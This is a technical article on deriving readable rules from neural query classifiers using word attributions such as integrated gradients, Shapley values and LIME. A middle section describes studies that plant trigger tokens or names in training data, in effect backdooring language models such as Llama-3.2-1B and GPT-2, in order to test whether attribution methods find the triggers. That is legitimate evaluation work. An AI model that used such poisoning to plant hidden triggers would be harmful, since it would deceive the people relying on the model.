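# Extracting readable rules from a neural query classifier's attributions

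## Query classifiers, attributions and rules

A query classifier assigns a short text, such as a question, a search query or a prompt, to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might assign "how many athletes are not ranked?" to the class "number". The classifier is now usually a neural network, which stores what it has learned in numerical weights, often millions of them, that people cannot read. Rule extraction restates the network's behaviour in sentences that a person can read and check, such as "if the question contains 'how many', the classifier outputs 'number'". One way to extract such rules starts from attributions, which are scores that measure how much each word in a single query contributed to the network's output.

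Short queries seem well suited to rule extraction because one or two words often determine the class. But a high attribution score for a word in one query does not establish a rule that holds for every query containing that word. Most of the work is in getting from such scores to general rules.

### What query classifiers do

Systems that answer factual questions were early users of query classifiers. *Learning Question Classifiers* (Li and Roth, 2002) defined question classification as mapping a question to one of k classes that constrain the answer. If a system can tell that "What Canadian city has the largest population?" asks for a city, it need only consider cities. The scheme has six coarse classes (abbreviation, entity, description, human, location, numeric value) and 50 fine ones. Some questions fit more than one class. For example, "What do bats eat?" could belong under food, plant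 or animal.

Assistants that carry out tasks need to identify the user's intent. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, collected queries for 150 intents in ten domains. For example, "nuke all items on my todo list" belongs to the class for updating a to-do list. They added queries that fit none of the 150, such as "how are my sports teams doing", because users do not know exactly what an assistant can do. The best classifier got about 96% of the ordinary queries right, but no system they tried identified more than 66% of the out-of-scope ones.

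Query classifiers have more recently been used as routers, which choose one language model from a pool to answer each query. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the router in GPT-5 chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and the user's explicit intent. Typing "think hard about this" counted as explicit intent, so the phrase worked much like a trigger phrase.

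Developers also use classifiers to screen prompts before they reach a model. Anthropic runs them on every user request to its Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models, and may send requests they flag, such as those for help building exploits, to its Opus models instead. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the classifiers are smaller AI systems, and the company expected them to block many legitimate biology questions. A biologist whose question was blocked would presumably want to know which words triggered the block.

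A large language model can do much of this sorting with no training on the classes, but small classifiers are still useful where the classes are stable, labels are plentiful and speed matters. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) compared RoBERTa, a small network that they trained on labelled queries, with the language model Claude Haiku, which received only the list of intents. On ATIS, a set of airline queries, RoBERTa scored 95.9% and Claude 84.1%. On the 150 intents, the two scored about the same (89.1% and 88.5%). RoBERTa took 2.4 milliseconds per query and Claude took 981. Claude was much better at spotting out-of-scope queries, and it could handle a new list of intents without retraining.

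In the same comparison, a plain linear model over single words and word pairs scored 95.2% on ATIS, almost level with RoBERTa. Part of that score is easy to get, since about 71% of the test queries belong to one class, but it suggests that words and word pairs carry most of the information that separates the classes there. On the 150 intents, the linear model scored 80.9%, eight points below RoBERTa. How much of a classifier's behavior short, readable rules can capture probably depends a good deal on the classes.

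### Trigger phrases, and the wish to have rules back

People can sort queries into classes with hand-written rules. Such a rule usually relies on a trigger phrase, a word or phrase whose presence points to a class. For example, "when" at the start of a question indicates that the answer should be a date. Li and Roth quote rules from earlier question-answering systems, in which a query that starts with "who" or "whom" gets the class person and one that starts with "where" gets location. If the query starts with "which" or "what", the class depends on the main noun, so "what city" indicates a city.

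Rules like these cover many questions and are reasonably accurate, but they fail when people reword the questions. "What tourist attractions are there in Reims?", "What attracts tourists to Reims?" and "What is worth seeing in Reims?" all ask for locations, but no single trigger phrase identifies all three. This was the main argument for learning the classifier from examples.

The argument is more about labour than accuracy. In *High Accuracy Rule-based Question Classification using Question Syntax and Semantics*, Tayyar Madabushi and Lee (2016) built a classifier purely from rules and reached 97.2% on the 50 fine classes, where the best earlier result was 91.6%. (They didn't look at the test questions while writing rules but did run the system on them at intervals, so the figure may be slightly inflated.) Their rules are much more complex than "starts with who". The system parses the question,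 fills a fixed set of slots with its question word, nouns and verbs, and then checks those words against groups from the dictionary database WordNet. The group for "occupation" has 283 members. A rule can then classify a question with "what" followed by an occupation noun in the right slot as asking for an individual person.

One reason to extract rules from a working neural classifier is to debug it. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) studied a network that answers questions about tables. For the question "which nation earned the most gold medals?", it selected operations that included taking the first row. The answer was right only because the table happened to list nations in order of rank. It would still count as correct in an accuracy score, but a readable account of the network's behaviour would show how the network reached it.

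Rules are also used because they help explain a system to both users and developers. Dhamdhere, McCurley and colleagues (*Abductive Matching in Question Answering*, 2017) built a system that answers questions about tables mostly with hand-written rules, and used machine learning only to guess at missing pieces. They chose this design because it is easier to debug and lets the system show users where it is guessing. The system identifies question types entirely by rule. For example, "how many" suggests a count, and "after" suggests a question about order. Some rules need more than a phrase; to recognise a choice between two things, the system requires the word "or" and two matches in the table.

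That system also illustrates a third motive, adding new rules to rule-based software. Its underlying parser was used in Google Analytics and Google Spreadsheets, and a parser of that kind can use a new trigger phrase directly, but not a neural network's weights.

Readable patterns can sometimes replace a neural component. In *Routing Without Embeddings*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 128 regular expressions (text-matching patterns) to approximate features found inside another language model. They used the matches to choose which model should answer a query. Averaged over four benchmarks, the patterns gave 76.43% routing accuracy, against 76.41% for the best neural text encoder. The median decision took 2.2 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while a small neural encoder took 19.5 milliseconds on a graphics chip. However, sending every query to the single best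 model already scored 73.50% on average, so both the patterns and the best neural encoder gained only about three points over not routing. A large collection of decision trees uses the matches to choose the model, so a person can read each pattern but not the decision as a whole.

### A network that classifies sentences

The network in the experiment below follows a design from Kim (2014), *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*. It is small by today's standards, and its parts are simple enough to work through by hand.

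Each word first becomes an embedding, a list of 300 numbers. Kim took most of these embeddings from a set that other researchers had trained on 100 billion words of news text. In that set, words used in similar ways have similar numbers. A nine-word question therefore becomes a sequence of nine lists.

Next come the filters. A filter is a set of weights that slides along the strip and scores every run of h neighbouring words. For the run starting at word i the score is

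c_i = f(w · x_{i:i+h−1} + b),

where x_{i:i+h−1} is the embeddings of the h words joined end to end, w the filter's weights, b a constant, and f a simple function that, in Kim's experiments, turns negative values into zero. Kim used runs of three, four and five words, with 100 filters for each length. In "what is the total number of points scored ?", which has nine tokens if the question mark counts as one, a three-word filter produces seven scores and a five-word filter five.

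The network then keeps only the highest score from each filter, a step called max-over-time pooling. This leaves 300 numbers, one per filter, regardless of the question's length. Each number is the score of the run of words that best matched the filter, without that run's position in the question.

The last layer is linear. For each class, it multiplies the 300 numbers by that class's weights and adds the products. The softmax function then turns these totals into probabilities that sum to one, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

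Versions of this network scored between 91.2% and 93.6% on Li and Roth's six coarse question classes. The only better result in Kim's comparison was 95.0%, from an older kind of classifier whose inputs included 60 hand-coded rules.

### What an attribution measures and what a rule claims

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) formally defines attribution. Let F(x) be the network's output, such as the probability of the class "number", for an input x with parts x_1 to x_n. For a query, the parts are its words, represented as embeddings. Let x′ be a baseline, an "empty" input used for comparison. An attribution is a list of scores a_1 to a_n, where a_i is the contribution of x_i to F(x) relative to the baseline. The baseline is needed because holding a word responsible for an output means comparing that output with what would have happened without the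 word. A negative score means that the word counted against the class.

An attribution explains the classifier's output for one query. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, call this a local explanation and contrast it with a global explanation, which describes the trained model apart from any particular prediction. A rule is part of a global explanation. It has the form "if the query matches this pattern, the classifier outputs this class", and it applies to every matching query, including those nobody has looked at.

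A rule predicts which class the classifier will give to queries that match its pattern, so its error can be measured. The rule's coverage is the share of queries that match the pattern, and its precision is the share of those matching queries to which the classifier gives the rule's class. A set of rules is measured by its fidelity, which is the share of all queries on which the rule set and the classifier give the same class.

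In an invented example with 1,000 questions, 180 contain "how many", and the classifier labels 171 of those "number". The rule "how many means number" has a coverage of 18% and a precision of 95%. If a full set of rules, with a default class for questions that match no rule, gives the same label as the classifier on 880 of the 1,000 questions, its fidelity is 88%.

Precision and fidelity measure how well rules agree with the classifier, not with the correct answers. A rule set that reproduces all of a bad classifier's predictions, including its mistakes, has perfect fidelity. (Li and Roth use "precision" differently, for the share of questions that their classifier gets right.) High precision also does not show that a pattern causes the classifier's predictions. If four of the 1,000 questions contain the name "charles" and the classifier calls all four yes/no questions, the rule "charles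 means yes/no" has a precision of 100%. But all four may also begin with "did", which could be the actual reason for the predictions.

### The experiment on questions about tables

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up the network's gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input. They tried it on two image networks, two text networks and a chemistry network. One of the text networks classified questions by the type of answer required, and their stated aim there was to see whether they could look inside a learned model and derive new rules.

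The questions came from WikiTableQuestions, a dataset that *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (Pasupat and Liang, 2015) introduced. It holds 22,033 questions about 2,108 Wikipedia tables, each with at least eight rows and five columns. Paid crowd workers wrote trivia questions about a table, following one of 36 prompts for each question. The prompts were meant to draw out harder wording, for example by asking workers to use the word "first" or a synonym. Other workers then answered the questions, and Pasupat and Liang kept only the roughly 69% on which at least two workers agreed. The prompts matter for rule extraction because some phrasing in the data may come from them rather than from how people ordinarily ask questions.

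Each record in the dataset consists of a question, a table and an answer, with no label for the type of answer. A classifier of answer types needs such labels, and Sundararajan and colleagues do not explain how they assigned them.

They trained a network of Kim's design on these questions and used integrated gradients to score the words. Their baseline was a query whose embeddings are all zero. They argue that this baseline suits text networks, even though no real question looks like it, because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so a zero embedding is the limiting case of an unimportant word. They then printed nine questions with each word coloured red for a positive score, blue for a negative score and grey for none.

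| Predicted class | Question |
|---|---|
| Number | how many townships have a population above 50 ? |
| Number | what is the difference in population between fora and masilo |
| Number | how many athletes are not ranked ? |
| Number | what is the total number of points scored ? |
| Text string | which film was before the audacity of democracy ? |
| Date or time | which year did she work on the most films ? |
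| Date or time | what year was the last school established ? |
| Date or time | when did ed sheeran get his first number one of the year ? |
| Yes/no | did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish ? |

The attribution scores largely agreed with rules that people already used. For example, "how many" indicated a numeric answer, as it would in any hand-written rule set. This is mild evidence that the method picks out sensible words, but a rule writer would learn nothing new from it.

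Sundararajan and colleagues present it as a new rule that questions containing "total number" seek numeric answers. The rule is good but only modestly novel. Two years earlier, Pasupat and Liang had tried a hand-coded list of words that trigger a counting operation, based on co-occurrence statistics from the same dataset, and it already included "total", along with "how" and "many". They used the list for a slightly different purpose, to choose an operation on the table rather than a type of answer.

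In the remaining finding, the word "charles" served as a trigger for the class yes/no in the question about the basketball player Charles Oakley. A first name is no reason to expect a yes or a no. If the classifier does follow this pattern, the pattern is a spurious rule, one that holds for the classifier but gives no good reason for the class. Testing this requires changing the name and observing the output.

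Turning a word into a rule takes care, even with only these nine questions. "Did" is the obvious trigger for the yes/no question, but it also occurs in two of the date questions, so the rule has to require it at the beginning. "Number" occurs in the question about Ed Sheeran, which asks for a date, so a rule that used "number" without requiring "total" in front of it would wrongly match that question.

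The experiment demonstrates an attribution method adequately, but it is incomplete as rule extraction. Sundararajan and colleagues do not report the classifier's accuracy, so readers cannot judge whether its rules are worth copying. They show coloured words for nine questions but no scores combined over the whole dataset, so it is unclear whether "charles" matters in many questions or only in one. They do not list the rules they found, and they did not test the ones they name, either by measuring coverage and precision or by editing questions. Their conclusion also states that they have not addressed interactions between input features or the network's logic. "Total number" may well involve such an interaction, because separate scores for "total" and "number" do not show whether the network needs both.

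## Scoring the words of one query

Integrated gradients, the method used to colour the questions about tables, is one of several ways to score the words of a single query. Most of these methods compare the classifier's output on the full query with its output when some or all of the words are missing. They differ in how they remove words and how they divide the credit. The user first has to choose which output to explain and what to substitute for a missing word, and both choices can change the scores considerably.

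### Choosing an output and a baseline

Kim's network computes a total for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. A user can explain the predicted class's probability, its logit, or the difference between its logit and another class's.

A probability is easy to interpret, but it barely changes once it is close to 0 or 1. A logit is unbounded, but it leaves out the competing classes. If a word adds 1 to the logit of every class, the softmax function cancels the addition and the prediction stays the same, yet the word still gets a score of 1 for "number". The difference between two logits avoids this problem. It explains why the classifier chose "number" over, say, "date", so the second class should usually be the runner-up. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) used this difference to study a network that classifies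 film reviews as positive or negative.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the network's output for any baseline is close to zero, so that the attributions add up to nearly all of the output for the query. They set the embeddings to zero, but a user can instead replace each word with a padding token (filler that evens out the length of texts), the token for unknown words, or the mask token that some networks see during training in place of hidden words. If the network expects markers at the start and end of a text, the baseline should keep them, as it did when Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a translation network.

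### Adding up the gradients

The gradient of F with respect to an input number x_i is the rate at which the output changes when x_i changes slightly. Integrated gradients takes the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and multiplies it by the distance that x_i travels:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the embeddings move from their baseline values to their actual ones. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points:

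IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ_{k=1…m} ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to get within 5% of the integral. For the translation network, which is highly nonlinear, they used 100 to 1,000.

The formula gives one score for each number in an embedding, so a word in Kim's network gets 300 scores. Adding them gives a single score for the word. Many newer networks also split words into pieces ("townships" might become "township" and "s"), and the scores of the pieces have to be merged too. Adding is the natural choice at both stages because it preserves the total. Eshuijs and colleagues also tried keeping only the highest score among a name's pieces, which made little difference to their results. However, they used absolute values, which removed the sign that a rule writer needs to tell which class each word favours.

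The final check is to add the scores of all the words and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). If the two differ by more than a few per cent, the sum that approximates the integral needs more steps.

### A worked example

Suppose that a tiny classifier gives the class "number" the probability

F = σ(−3 + 2·how + 4·many + 0·films).

Each word's variable is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With no words, F = σ(−3) = 0.047, and for "how many films", F = σ(3) = 0.953. The attributions divide the difference between these values, which is 0.905 when computed before rounding.

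On the straight line from the baseline to the query, all three variables equal α, so the sum inside the sigmoid is −3 + 6α. The gradient for each word is its weight times the slope of the sigmoid at that point. The slope averages 0.905/6 = 0.151 over the line. "How" therefore gets 2 × 0.151 = 0.302, "many" gets 4 × 0.151 = 0.603 and "films" gets 0. The three scores add to 0.905.

"Many" gets exactly twice as much attribution as "how" because the words affect the output only through one weighted sum. The slope of the sigmoid changes along the line, but at each point it is the same for all three words, so their gradients always have the same ratio as their weights. In a network with several layers, the ratio of the gradients can vary from point to point, so the weights no longer predict how the attribution is divided among the words.

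A simpler method, gradient times input, multiplies each variable by the gradient at the query. The slope of the sigmoid there is only 0.045, so "how" gets 0.090 and "many" gets 0.181. Their total is 0.271, less than a third of the actual change. The sigmoid is almost flat at the input, so a slight change to either word would barely affect the output, even though removing the word would affect it noticeably. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by including the steep middle of the curve. Even with six steps, it gives 0.299 and 0.599, for a total of 0.898. With a single step, it gives the same scores as gradient times input.

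If the user explains the logit instead, both methods give 2 and 4, because the logit in this example is a weighted sum with no flat part.

### What the axioms establish

An odd-looking attribution may come from a bad method or from a classifier that behaves oddly, and experiments often cannot separate the two. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore argued from axioms, which are properties that they think any attribution method should have. Three of them matter most here:

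- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a score other than zero. A companion axiom gives zero to any feature that never affects the output.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, however different they are inside.

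Integrated gradients satisfies completeness because of the chain rule. Each small step along the line changes F by the sum, over all features, of the gradient times the distance moved. A feature's score is its own part of that sum, added up over all the steps. Sensitivity follows because, if only one feature changes, its score must equal the whole change in F.

Plain gradients fail the sensitivity test. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of 0 even though increasing it from 0 raised the output. Integrated gradients gives it a score of 1. Two other methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass the output's score backwards through the network one layer at a time. Both fail implementation invariance because they can give different scores for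 two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed such a pair.

They also claimed that the axioms single out integrated gradients. They argued that only methods that add up gradients along some path satisfy a certain set of axioms, and that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to features with equal roles. Other researchers later found counterexamples to both parts of this argument. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) recount these in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* and repair the claim by changing the axioms. In one version, they consider only paths on which no feature turns back towards its baseline value. Among these, the straight line is the only one that gives equal scores to features with equal roles and whose scores do not depend on the units of the inputs.

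The repaired results give integrated gradients a sound mathematical basis only if one accepts the extra conditions. They also don't show that the straight line is a sensible path for text. The point halfway between a blank and "many" doesn't correspond to any word, and the network was never trained on such an input.

The integral can also be undefined. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of a function that returns the larger of two inputs. If the inputs are equal all along the path, the function's gradient is undefined there. Kim's network keeps the highest score from each filter, so a query that repeats a phrase can produce such a tie, which the software then has to break by some convention.

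### Alternatives and their costs

The most direct alternative is to leave out one word at a time and record how far the output falls. In the worked example, F falls by 0.222 without "how" and by 0.684 without "many". These drops add up to 0.905 because the example is symmetrical, but in general they need not. Suppose that "how" and "many" both had a weight of 6. Either word alone would then bring the probability to 0.953, so leaving one out of the full query would lower F by only 0.047. Both words would look unimportant, whereas integrated gradients would give each 0.476.

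Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, handle this case better. They consider every order in which the words could be added to an empty query, and average how much the output changes when a given word arrives:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S)]

Here n is the number of words, S runs over all sets of words that exclude word i, and F(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. In the case with two weights of 6, each word again gets 0.476. With the original weights, the Shapley values are 0.222 for "how" and 0.684 for "many", compared with 0.302 and 0.603 from integrated gradients. Both pairs satisfy completeness, and neither is a mistake. The two methods differ more on an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients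 gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that choosing between these results is somewhat subjective.

SHAP is a family of methods for computing or estimating Shapley values. An exact calculation needs the classifier's output for all 2^n combinations of a query's n words. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. That rules it out for images and long documents, but queries are short. "What is the total number of points scored ?" has nine tokens and therefore 512 combinations. At the 2.4 milliseconds per query that Rodrigues and Vas measured for RoBERTa, running them one after another would take about 1.2 seconds.

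LIME also runs the classifier on copies of the query with random words missing. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and uses the model's coefficients as the words' scores. KernelSHAP, one of the SHAP methods, fits the same kind of model with weights chosen so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values when it includes every combination of missing words. When either method draws its copies at random, the scores can vary from run to run.

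All these methods can give the classifier unnatural text. "How films" is not a question people ask, so a drop in the output may partly reflect the unnatural wording rather than the importance of "many".

Anchors, a related method, returns a rule instead of scores. It looks for a set of words that, when kept in place while the other words vary, keeps the prediction the same with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a tolerance the user chooses. This threshold is essentially a target for the rule's precision, but that precision is measured on artificial variations of one query, so an anchor that holds for variations of "how many films" may still fail on other questions that contain the same words.

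Relevance propagation needs much less computation, roughly one forward and one backward pass, but it requires a rule for every type of layer. Researchers have extended it to transformers, the networks behind current language models, by adding rules for attention, the mechanism that combines information from different words. Attention weights are a poor substitute for attributions because, as Sarpong and Commey explain, quite different weights can produce nearly the same prediction.

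| Method | Access needed | Cost for a nine-token query | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300 gradient calculations | Signed scores that add up |
| Leaving one word out | Outputs only | 10 runs | Signed scores |
| Exact Shapley values | Outputs only | 512 runs | Signed scores that add up |
| LIME | Outputs only | Often 1,000 to 3,000 runs, though only 512 differ | Signed scores |
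| Anchors | Outputs only | Many runs, depending on the search | A rule for one query |
| Relevance propagation | All layers of the network | One pass forwards and one backwards | Signed scores |

### Tests with planted triggers

Attribution methods are hard to test on an ordinary classifier because nobody knows which words the classifier relies on. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoided this problem by adding texts with artificial tokens to a training set and letting those tokens determine the labels. In the simplest version, a single token determined the class. In another, the token counted only if a second special token was also present. In the last, two tokens appeared together and their order determined the class.

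Networks trained on the altered data learned to rely on the planted tokens. They correctly classified at least 99.7% of new texts containing these tokens, while networks trained on the original data did no better than chance. A good attribution method should therefore rank the planted tokens highest.

The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top, for film reviews averaging 20 tokens. Bastings and colleagues call this share precision, which is different from the precision of a rule. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word, and BERT is a transformer. Integrated gradients explains the logit here.

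| Method | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word token (LSTM) or mask token (BERT) | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
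| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

With the zero baseline, integrated gradients found all the single-token triggers in the LSTM but only 29% of those in BERT, no better than gradient times input. Using the mask token as the baseline instead raised the BERT figure to 71%, but explaining the probability rather than the logit lowered it to 48%. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference.

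The crudest method, taking the length of each token's gradient vector, worked best for BERT. But a length is never negative, so it cannot show which class a word favours. Averaging the vector's components instead of taking its length reduced the result for single tokens from 0.99 to about 0.4. LIME was the only method in the table that did reasonably well throughout.

Removing words also did best in more recent tests on language models. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to give one fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. They measured how much of each method's attribution fell on that word. Removing words scored a perfect 1.000, sampled Shapley values 0.669, LIME 0.367, KernelSHAP 0.135 and integrated gradients 0.040. On a second version of the model, which responded to the trigger less reliably, the order was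 the same but no method scored above 0.078.

This test suits leaving words out especially well, since a single word controls the response and nothing else in the prompt can replace it. The method does much worse when either of two words is enough to trigger the response, as the example with two weights of 6 shows. The poor result for integrated gradients is harder to explain. Lee and colleagues suspect that the cause is the straight line, which passes through points that correspond to no text. Integrated gradients gave exactly the expected scores on small hand-built networks that compute a logical AND or OR of numerical inputs.

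Eshuijs and colleagues planted words much more like "charles", a first name that triggered the class yes/no. They inserted actors' names into film reviews so that one name went with positive reviews and another with negative ones, and trained the language model GPT-2 to classify the reviews. With planted names in only 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy fell by 33 percentage points when a review contained the name that went with the opposite class. They then compared the scores of planted names with those of random names in the same reviews. LIME separated the two groups better than integrated gradients did.

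Their own new method did too. It traces the output back through the attention heads that push most strongly towards one label. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between words. The method needs one run of the network, while LIME needs 3,000. However, it tends to give high scores to the words where the network has gathered its information. In the rating "4/10", for example, it scores "10" above "4", so a rule writer could easily mistake the end of a phrase for the trigger.

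There is less evidence on relevance propagation in transformers. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) introduces a method that contrasts a network's activations on different texts, and reports that it beat two forms of relevance propagation on news articles classified by BERT. The test was whether deleting high-scoring words changed the output more than deleting low-scoring ones. Because the comparison comes from the paper that introduced the winning method, it is weak evidence about how the older methods rank in general.

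### Tests on intent classifiers

Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya (2025) make the most relevant comparison on real queries in *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification*. They used airline queries from ATIS and requests from SNIPS, a dataset with seven intents such as booking a restaurant. To decide which words should matter, they automatically parsed each query and marked its main predicate (usually the verb) and the words that depend on it most directly. In "Book a table at the top-rated pub in Garner", for example, "book" is the requested action and "table" is what the request is about. They marked words in about 21,000 queries this way.

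Three language specialists tested the marking by choosing the intent of 200 queries from each dataset after seeing only the marked words. They chose correctly for 96.3% of the ATIS queries and 97.8% of the SNIPS queries. The marked words therefore usually contain enough information for a person to identify the intent, though the classifier may use other words.

Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya tested the five highest-scoring words from each method for plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility measures how well the five words match the marked ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Faithfulness measures how much the classifier's prediction depends on the five words. One measure of faithfulness, comprehensiveness, is the fall in the predicted class's probability when those words are removed, so higher is better. Another, sufficiency, is the fall when only those words remain, so a value near zero is better.

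| Dataset and network | Plausibility: integrated gradients | Plausibility: LIME | Comprehensiveness: integrated gradients | Comprehensiveness: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS, Kim's design | 0.232 | 0.196 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| ATIS, BERT | 0.315 | 0.260 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| ATIS, RoBERTa | 0.323 | 0.253 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| SNIPS, Kim's design | 0.342 | 0.330 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| SNIPS, BERT | 0.412 | 0.370 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
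| SNIPS, RoBERTa | 0.413 | 0.360 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

In every row, integrated gradients picked words that agreed better with the marking, while LIME picked words whose removal had a larger effect. The same was true for an LSTM. The effect of removal matters more for rule extraction, since a rule should describe what the classifier does, not what a person would do. But the differences are small, and comprehensiveness probably favours LIME because LIME also works by removing words.

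The plausibility scores look low partly because of how the test works. The marked part of a SNIPS query averages 3.4 words, so a method that always picks five can score only about 0.8 on such a query. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya also removed very common words from the marked parts, using a standard list that includes "how", "when" and "where". On a question classifier, a method would score lower for correctly identifying these words as triggers.

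Low plausibility can also mean that the classifier relies on the wrong word. For the query "At the Charlotte airport, how many different types of aircraft are there for us", BERT relied on "airport" and chose the airport class, which has more training examples than the aircraft class. The implausible attribution is useful here because it explains the error. When Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya trained BERT to focus on the marked words, its plausibility on ATIS rose from 0.315 to 0.346. Sufficiency also improved, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.49 to 0.45, so attributions that look more sensible to people are not necessarily more faithful by every measure.

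For a transformer that classifies queries, it seems best to start by scoring words by removing them, with exact Shapley values where queries are short enough. Integrated gradients is useful as a check, and it did well on the LSTM. But its zero baseline, which Sundararajan and colleagues recommended after working with older text networks, is a poor default for BERT.

### Signs of failure

The easiest failure to detect is a total that does not match the change in output. Gradient times input, for example, gave a total of 0.271 when the output had changed by 0.905. With integrated gradients, the usual cause is too few steps. If more steps do not close the gap, the sum may have left out some tokens' scores, or one side of the comparison may use probabilities and the other logits. A correct total does not show that the individual scores are right, because swapping the scores of "how" and "films"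 in the worked example would leave the total unchanged.

Another sign is that the classifier puts the baseline in the same class as the query. Suppose the constant in the worked example were +3 instead of −3. The empty query would have a probability of 0.953 for "number", which leaves only 0.047 to divide between the words: 0.016 for "how" and 0.032 for "many". The classifier outputs "number" with or without these words, so they do not explain the choice. Attributions for the logit would not show this, since they would still be 2 and 4. This could happen on data like ATIS, where one class covers about 71% of the test queries and a classifier may well give that class to an empty query.

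Scores can also change with the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the function x_1 × x_2 at the point (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input a score of one half. From (1, 0), it gives the whole score to x_2, because only x_2 has changed. Both answers are correct, but they explain different comparisons. In Bastings and colleagues' tests on BERT, a padding baseline found 79% of the single planted tokens but only 14% of the ordered pairs, while the mask token found 71% of each. At least two baselines are therefore worth trying, and any word whose score depends heavily on the choice is suspect.

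Agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence that their scores are right. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie (2026) compared several methods on a sentiment classifier built on GPT-2. The methods scored features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. The rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but agreed poorly with the effects of changing the features. Xie tested internal features, not words, but the result is a good reason to check a few high-scoring words by removing or replacing them.

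Attribution software can also contain errors. Lee and colleagues found that Captum, a popular attribution library, applied one step of DeepLIFT to probabilities, although the method's inventors had prescribed it for logits. On a test in which some inputs should have scored zero, the library's version had an average error of 62.9, and the corrected version had none. A useful check for any implementation is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and compute the scores again. If the scores hardly change, they do not describe what the network has learned.

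## Combining scores across many queries

Ten thousand queries produce ten thousand lists of word scores, too many to read. Aggregation combines them into one score per word and class, so a rule writer can look at, for example, the 20 words that push the classifier most strongly towards "number". The calculation is usually little more than a sum or an average, but someone has to choose the queries, group them, decide what to do with negative scores and correct for how common each word is. A poor choice can put "the" or "charles" at the top of the list.

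### Choosing and grouping the queries

The queries should resemble those the rules are meant to describe, so a log of real queries is best where one exists. *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) and *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) both used test data, which their networks had not seen in training. The SHAP software averages over the training data instead, as *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) describes. Training queries are useful for finding out what a network has memorised. In either case, rules need testing on queries that were not used to find them, so it is worth setting some aside.

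Text repeated from templates can distort the counts. For example, more than 1% of the test comments in one Wikipedia dataset began with "redirect talk:" (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2022, *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*). A rule writer can count such near-copies once or group them separately.

Computing time is rarely a reason to use only a few queries. Exact Shapley values for 10,000 queries of nine tokens take about three and a half hours to compute with a classifier as fast as RoBERTa. A sample is enough for common words, but a word that occurs four times in 10,000 queries may not occur at all in a sample of 1,000.

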